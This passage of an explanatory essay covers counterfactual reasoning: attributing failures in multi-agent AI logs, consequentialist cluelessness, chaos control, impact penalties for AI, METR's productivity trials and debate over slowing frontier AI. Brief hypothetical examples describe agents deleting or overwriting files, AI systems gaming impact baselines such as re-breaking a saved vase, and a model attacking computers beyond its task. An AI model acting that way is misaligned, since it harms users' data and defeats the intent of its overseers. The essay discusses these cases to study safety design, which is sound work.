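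*Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) improved on this by having the model follow Pearl's three steps: infer why an agent acted as it did, propose a minimal correction, and predict how the run would have continued. The share of steps the model identified correctly rose from 17% to 47% on systems assembled by an algorithm, and from 12% to 29% on systems built by people. Today's models are much more capable and may do better.

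But a higher score would only show closer agreement with the people who marked the logs. They were also judging a counterfactual, and nobody had rerun the systems to check whether correcting the marked step would have led to success. *AgenTracer* (2025) gets more reliable labels by replaying failed runs with corrected steps and by inserting errors into successful ones. Even then, one successful replay shows only that success was possible after the correction.

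The definition can also fail to pick out any step. Suppose two agents, working separately, both try to delete the folder. Correcting either one alone would have changed nothing, just as the prisoner would have died without Bob's shot, so neither error is decisive. If instead one agent deletes the folder and the other overwrites the only backup with an empty file, correcting either one would have left the office with its files, and the earliest-step rule selects whichever error came first.

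A log reader is still useful for choosing which steps to resample. The methods answer different questions:

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Does the run come out the same when nothing changes? | Repeated replays |
| What would this run have become with the same luck? | Reusing the recorded noise |
| Would the agent have behaved in a similar way in another situation? | Inferring noise for meanings |
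| How much did this step raise the chance of failure? | Resampling before and after it |
| Which steps should investigators examine first? | Having a language model read the log |

To answer the second question, the office must have saved the agent's random numbers, the exact software and hardware settings, and a copy of the files before anything went wrong. With only the transcript and access to the same model, it can estimate how often an agent told to "archive" the files would delete the folder, but it can't determine whether this agent would have.

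## Can policies be compared when their distant effects are unpredictable?

A city choosing between two bus timetables needs the interventional distribution for each one, not knowledge of what would have happened in any past case. A trial on a few routes could give good estimates of waiting times and passenger numbers. But the timetable will also change who sits next to whom, who gets home a minute later and, eventually, which people are born. Nobody can predict these effects, which continue long after the trial. If they matter as much as waiting times do, it is unclear why anyone should prefer one timetable to the other.

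### Lenman's bandit

The philosopher James Lenman used this problem to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), he imagines a bandit who raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC and, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman. Suppose she is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Sparing her would have saved two lives but led, many generations later, to millions of deaths. The bandit couldn't have known this, and Lenman argues that we are all in his position. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* describe the foreseeable consequences of such actions as a drop in the ocean.

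A trivial act can set off such a chain. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) gives the example of someone who pauses on the way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them are in slightly different places than they would have been, and they delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and the delay will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child grows up, and everything that child does is a consequence of the pause.

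Greaves argues that the number of people whose identity depends on the pause grows with each generation. This is a reply to the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who thought that remote consequences fade like ripples on a pond. The good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out. Suppose that helping the old lady brings a benefit of 1 and also causes 10,000 independent distant effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The sum of n such effects has an average size of about √(2n/π), which here is about 80. The chance that they cancel exactly is 0.8%, and the chance that helping turns out better overall is 50.4%.

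Greaves accepts that we can't know which action will turn out better, but argues that decisions can rest on expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Each distant effect contributes ½ × 1 − ½ × 1 = 0, so the expected benefit of helping is still 1. *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, a more recent reply to Lenman, likewise argues that high stakes nobody can see don't undermine ordinary judgments about expected value.

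Comparing actions by expected value requires only probabilities, so it also avoids a problem that Hájek (2024) raises in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*. The standard idea that one action is better than another if its consequences are better presupposes a fact about the whole history that would follow from each action. On Hájek's view of counterfactuals there is no such fact, because an action such as helping someone can be done in countless slightly different ways, which could lead to different histories.

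### Why the unknown effects might balance

Greaves's reply assumes that each distant effect is as likely to follow from one action as from the other. Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when we have no more evidence for one than for another. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each cover has a single colour. The probability that the book is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are red and nine other colours. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that the principle has no independent defence, but argues that without it we would have to abandon practical rationality altogether.

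For many distant effects, mixing gives a better reason than indifference to assign the same probability whichever act we choose. Suppose someone is 90% sure that helping the old lady would bring rain to her town on a certain day ten years later, and that walking past would keep it dry. Greaves points out that without some principle of indifference, we can't criticise this person for choosing an arbitrary number. But if it rains there on a third of days, mixing leads to a one-third chance of rain, whether or not anyone helps, for almost any reasonably smooth probability distribution over the exact starting states. To get 90%, the person would have to favour starting states scattered in threads far too fine for any instrument to detect, and no evidence could support that pattern. The one-third figure also doesn't depend on how anyone divides up the possibilities.

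Births are similar. Two parents could have any of an enormous number of genetically different children, and delaying conception by a few seconds replaces one random draw with another from almost the same distribution. The child will be different, but we have no reason to expect a better or worse one.

The chances have to even out quickly, because consequentialists add up effects over all future time. If helping changes the chance of rain by 10 percentage points on the first day and half as much on each day after that, the total effect is only 0.2 rainy days. If the change is instead half its original size on the second day, a third on the third and so on, the total grows without limit. A proof therefore has to show that a system mixes fast enough, not just that it mixes eventually.

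### Effects that don't balance

Mixing removes the effect of a change only on features of a system that stop depending on its earlier state. A policy that raises the level of carbon dioxide changes the long-run frequencies of different kinds of weather. Population size varies slowly, so a policy that changes it may make a difference for centuries. Extinction is irreversible, so mixing does not remove the effect of a policy that makes it more likely. History as a whole probably does not settle into long-run frequencies.

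Greaves calls the problem with such effects complex cluelessness. We have some reasons to think that one action's unforeseen effects are systematically better than another's, other reasons to think that they are systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. In her example, a charity's bed nets save children from malaria, but they may also change how many children families have and how large later generations are. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good for the people in it and that it would be bad for them.

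Suppose the lives saved are worth 100 and the effect on later generations is either +1,000 or −1,000. If p is the probability that it is positive, the expected value is

100 + 1,000 × (2p − 1)

With p at 0.5 this is 100, the same as if we had ignored later generations. At 0.45 it is zero, and at 0.4 it is −100. If well-informed people can reasonably hold any value of p between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected value lies anywhere from −100 to 300. The principle of indifference doesn't help, because it applies only when the evidence is symmetrical, and here the evidence on each side is different.

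*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. The distinction does seem too sharp if it divides whole actions into two kinds. Helping the old lady changes later weather unpredictably, but it may also have a systematic effect by making a passer-by slightly more inclined to help strangers. The distinction works better when applied to individual effects. Mixing justifies ignoring the changes in the weather when comparing actions, but not the effect on the passer-by.

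### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Even the range from −100 to 300 covers only effects that somebody has thought of. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that we can't conceive of many of the futures that matter, so the usual method of listing outcomes and averaging them doesn't apply. He also doubts that intuition can account for the missing possibilities precisely enough. He instead uses an expected value that explicitly allows for them, but so little evidence constrains this allowance that the result is too imprecise to rank one strategy above another.

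Suppose the possibilities no one has thought of could add anything between −2,000 and 2,000 to the estimate for the bed nets. The range of −100 to 300 would then become −2,100 to 2,300, and better research on population would barely change it.

The later *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument* limits the conclusion to impartial altruism, which gives equal weight to everyone affected, however distant. The conclusion doesn't imply that nothing we do matters all things considered. Someone can still have good reason to keep a promise or protect their own children from malaria.

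*The Train to Arbitraryland*, a reply to DiGiovanni, objects that there is no clear line between problems we understand well enough to trust a best guess and problems that call for suspending judgment. It also argues that in at least some contrived cases, a person can justifiably prefer one action on impartial grounds. In one such case, the last living creature in the universe has a headache and an hour to live, and one of two otherwise identical buttons would cure it. Pressing that button is better, since no unexpected effect could hurt anyone later. The hard cases lie somewhere between this one and a policy that affects the next thousand years.

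Mixing narrows the disagreement a little further. It applies to every later event in the part of the system that mixes, including events nobody has imagined, so we don't need to list every way a pause at the kerb could change the weather. But DiGiovanni's argument remains strong for unimagined effects on things that last.

### Steering with small corrections

Distant effects are most worrying when nobody can revise the policy once it is chosen. A policy that includes regular corrections requires predicting much less far ahead. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) describes how tiny repeated adjustments can hold a chaotic system in a regular pattern, even though nobody can predict its path far ahead.

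The population model from earlier sections, where x this year becomes r·x(1 − x) next year, shows how. With r at 3.8, the population varies irregularly between about 0.18 and 0.95. A population of exactly 0.7368 would stay there, but a small gap above or below this value becomes 1.8 times as large each year and switches sides. Suppose a wildlife manager can change r by up to 0.02 each year, for instance by putting out more or less food. The procedure has four steps.

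1. Choose a target that the system could follow without help, and measure two numbers near it: how fast gaps grow, and how the system responds to the control. Here the gap is multiplied by −1.8 each year, and a change in r moves next year's population by 0.194 times that change.
2. Wait until the system comes close to the target by itself. With changes limited to 0.02, the population has to be within about 0.002 of the target. If it visited every value in its range equally often, this would happen about once in 180 years.
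3. Choose the change in r that cancels next year's gap. Since −1.8 × gap + 0.194 × change = 0, the change is 9.28 × gap.
4. Measure the population again and repeat the correction every year.

If the population is 0.002 above the target, the manager raises r by 0.0186, which reduces the gap to about 0.00003 the next year. Without the correction, the gap would be 0.0036 the next year and about 0.1 after seven years.

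The manager needs only a rough model, because the gap shrinks as long as each correction is between 44% and 156% of the ideal size. Observations keep a weather model close to the real atmosphere by the same principle, except that the manager corrects the population itself instead of an estimate of it.

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, used forecasts to keep the Lorenz system on one of its two wings. They treated one simulation as nature and took noisy observations of it. At each observation, they updated an ensemble's estimate of the state and ran the ensemble forward. If any run crossed to the other wing, they took the difference between it and a run that stayed, shrank it to a small fixed size, and added it to the nature simulation as a push in the safer direction. When the forecasts looked far enough ahead, pushes smaller than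 3% of the observation error were enough. Fast error growth helped because it soon gave a tiny push a large effect.

After a few pushes, nobody could say when the uncontrolled system would have crossed to the other wing, but Miyoshi and Sun didn't need to know. Similarly, a city that adjusts its timetable every few months doesn't need to know what its streets would look like in thirty years under the timetable it rejected.

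This method works only if the controller observes the system often enough, roughly understands the short-term effect of the control, and acts before errors grow too large to correct. If errors double at each step, a delay of ten steps makes the necessary correction about a thousand times as large. Noise can also push the system outside the range where the control works, so that the controller has to wait for it to return. Most importantly, the damage must be reversible. No later correction brings back an extinct species, and an effect that first appears after fifty years may be impossible to undo by then. Complex cluelessness mostly concerns effects of this kind, so feedback reduces the problem but does not solve it.

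### AI systems that should change little

Some researchers want to build AI systems that do a task while leaving the rest of the world much as it was. The designers can't list every possible kind of damage, so they subtract a general penalty for impact from the system's reward:

score = reward for the task − μ × impact

where μ sets how heavily impact counts. An obvious way to measure impact is to compare the world with the world in which the AI had not acted. But a computer that prints one page warms the air slightly, and a month later every cloud is in a different place. If the penalty counts all such differences, printing a page gets about the same enormous penalty as burning down the office. A penalty that is equal for all actions drops out of the comparison, so the system would choose as if there were none. More intelligence wouldn't help, since even a superintelligence couldn't predict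 all the differences.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes coarser measures. One uses a very long list of quantities that describe the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, and compares the probabilities of their values with the AI switched on and switched off. Printing a page changes next month's air pressure in Dhaka but not the probability that it will be below any given value, so the penalty is close to zero. Another measure is how valuable it would be for people with many different goals to learn whether the AI had been switched on. If the news would change hardly anyone's plans, the impact is low.

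These measures work with chaos because they compare distributions, but this also means they can miss some harms. If an AI caused one person's death and prevented another's, the expected number of deaths would be unchanged. A longer list of quantities would catch more such cases, but it can't include harms that nobody knows how to measure. The penalty also rules out large benefits. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a way around this for tasks such as destroying an asteroid with a laser. One AI calculates the horizontal aim and another the vertical, each assuming that the other's answer will not be used. Each answer then has almost no impact by itself, but people can combine them and hit the asteroid. This is safe only if people know beforehand that the combined result is good.

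Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate two choices that a designer has to make. One is the baseline, the state with which to compare the actual state. The other is how to measure the difference. Each baseline they consider can go wrong:

| Baseline | Example of what can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The starting state | A person is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt. The AI stops them, because eating it would change the starting state. |
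| The state if the AI had never acted | The AI earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. It then puts the vase back to break, as it would have done without the AI. |
| The state if the AI did nothing at this step | The AI opens a door, and wind will knock over a vase unless it closes the door again. Doing nothing now leads to a broken vase, so the AI gets no credit for closing it. |

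Krakovna and colleagues prefer the last baseline, which they call stepwise inaction. It also suits a chaotic system best, because the two runs it compares start to differ only at the current step instead of months earlier. But many harms take time to appear. To catch them, the designer has to simulate both runs forward from each step, and the comparison becomes less reliable the further ahead the simulations run.

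Relative reachability measures the difference between states as the average loss in the AI's ability to reach other states. Suppose a room has ten possible arrangements, five of them with an unbroken vase, and the AI could have reached them all. Breaking the vase puts five of the ten out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Moving the vase to another shelf adds no penalty if the AI can easily move it back. Reversible changes therefore add little to the penalty, however many there are. But in the real world, no one can return every molecule of air to its place, so the designer still has to decide which differences between states matter.

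Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, use goals in place of states. Before each action, their system compares how well it could pursue a set of other goals after acting and after doing nothing, and it receives a penalty for any change, up or down. The penalty on increases is meant to discourage an AI from gaining power. In a follow-up, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the method in SafeLife, a set of puzzles built on the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which disturbing one pattern can destroy many others. A single randomly generated extra goal reduced side effects considerably. This is encouraging evidence for small artificial worlds, but it doesn't show which goals would protect the things people care about in a large one.

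### Did AI make programmers faster?

Questions about the effects of AI already in use are easier to answer, because researchers can sometimes randomise its use. In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. Becker, Rush and colleagues describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers listed 246 tasks, and a random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI tools.

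| | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the trial | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The programmers' estimates, given after they had finished the whole study, were counterfactual judgements. Someone who spent 119 minutes on a task with AI and believed it had saved 20% of the time was implying that the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it. The trial suggests that the average was nearer 100 minutes. The programmers were judging their own work, where chaos played almost no part, and they still got the direction of the effect wrong. The trial gave the right kind of evidence because it compared two groups of tasks instead of asking anyone to imagine how long a task would have taken otherwise.

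The result applied to tools that are now out of date. METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the original trial now seemed to finish tasks 18% faster with AI (confidence interval: 38% faster to 9% slower). Newly recruited programmers were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Leaving out the tasks on which AI helps most makes the measured speedup smaller. METR decided to change the trial's design.

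Making a task faster is also different from producing more software. In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. One possible reason is that coding is only part of the work. If it takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, the total time falls to

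0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77

of what it was, which allows 30% more releases. The activity could also consist of smaller or less useful changes, which the calculation ignores.

The two studies are compatible because METR measured the time experts needed for chosen tasks, while Demirer and colleagues followed the work through to products and users. To go a step further, from one programmer's releases to a whole industry's, researchers would also have to account for interference, since new apps compete for the same users. Anyone who uses such figures to predict AI's effect on an economy needs evidence for each step, because a large effect at one can almost disappear at the next.

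### Would slowing down buy a year or two?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to improve its models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that "an extra year or two" would make a disaster much less likely if it came before AI became critically capable and developers spent it making their systems safer.

This claim is conditional. Whether a particular rule would gain a year depends on how it affects the companies that follow it and on what their rivals do. Whether an extra year would make AI much safer is a separate question.

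*The companies that slow down.* The effect of a rule on a company's own schedule over the next few months is a short-range question, and the most promising one to study. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help develop later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

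| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying out | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. These estimates are medians of wide distributions. Those for the longer waiting period also assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, even small ones. If the estimates are roughly right, no single measure on the list would delay dangerous capabilities by a year.

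A company could test the start of this chain. Anthropic's 14-day trial should show whether researchers work more slowly without the new model or simply postpone some tasks and catch up later. Randomising the waiting period across research teams would give a better answer than asking the researchers, because the programmers in METR's study judged their own speed badly.

Slowing down American companies delays the arrival of dangerous AI only if nobody else builds it first. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's statement that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the gap between the best public American and Chinese models at about seven months. But Chinese companies learn a great deal from American ones, partly by training on the output of their models, and ChinaTalk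 estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

The speed of Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. Suppose American companies would otherwise reach some critical level in month 12, but slow down enough to reach it in month 30.

| Assumption about Chinese companies | They reach the level in | Delay for the world |
|---|---|---|
| They keep to their present schedule | month 19 | 7 months |
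| They lose all the help they now get | month 25 or 26 | 13 to 14 months |
| They always stay seven months behind | month 37 | 18 months |

An American slowdown gains a year only under the last two assumptions, and the middle one is generous. It treats Chinese companies as if they had never had any help, though they could keep learning from every American model already released. The estimate of 13 to 14 months also comes from a rough calculation. American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, which, judging by past trends, gives them a lead of about 13 months, and Chinese companies recover about half of that by training on American output.

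Better evidence may become available. Anthropic believes that new defences have cut the data that other companies can extract from its models by 90 to 99%. If the gap widens over the following year, Chinese progress depends heavily on this data, and a slowdown would give more time. If the gap stays at seven months, either the data matters less than ChinaTalk thinks or the companies have found another way to get it. Changes in chip supply over the same period could make the gap misleading on its own.

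An agreement with China could remove the problem, but someone would have to verify that both sides complied. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that satellites can count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Political reactions are even harder to predict. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". One serious accident could change those positions.

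Even a full two years would help only if researchers could use the time to make systems safer. Lifland doubts that two years would be enough and thinks getting the risk very low would take many years. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely at all.

Researchers could examine part of this question without waiting two years. They could take a model that sometimes attacks computers outside its assigned task, keep its abilities fixed, and let safety teams work on it for six months. They could then use tests the teams had not seen to measure whether the attacks became rarer. A large drop would support Amodei's claim for models of that kind. Applying the result to much more capable models would require extrapolating far beyond the data, so the answer would depend mostly on one's theory of how AI systems go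 wrong.

Anyone judging the policy afterwards would have to separate the same parts again. If American companies adopt a waiting period and models reach some agreed level of capability in 2029, supporters may say that models would otherwise have reached it in 2028. Records of how the waiting period affected each company's work could support a claim that it caused a delay of a few months. A claim that it caused the full year's delay would also need an account of how Chinese companies would have responded to American models that nobody built.
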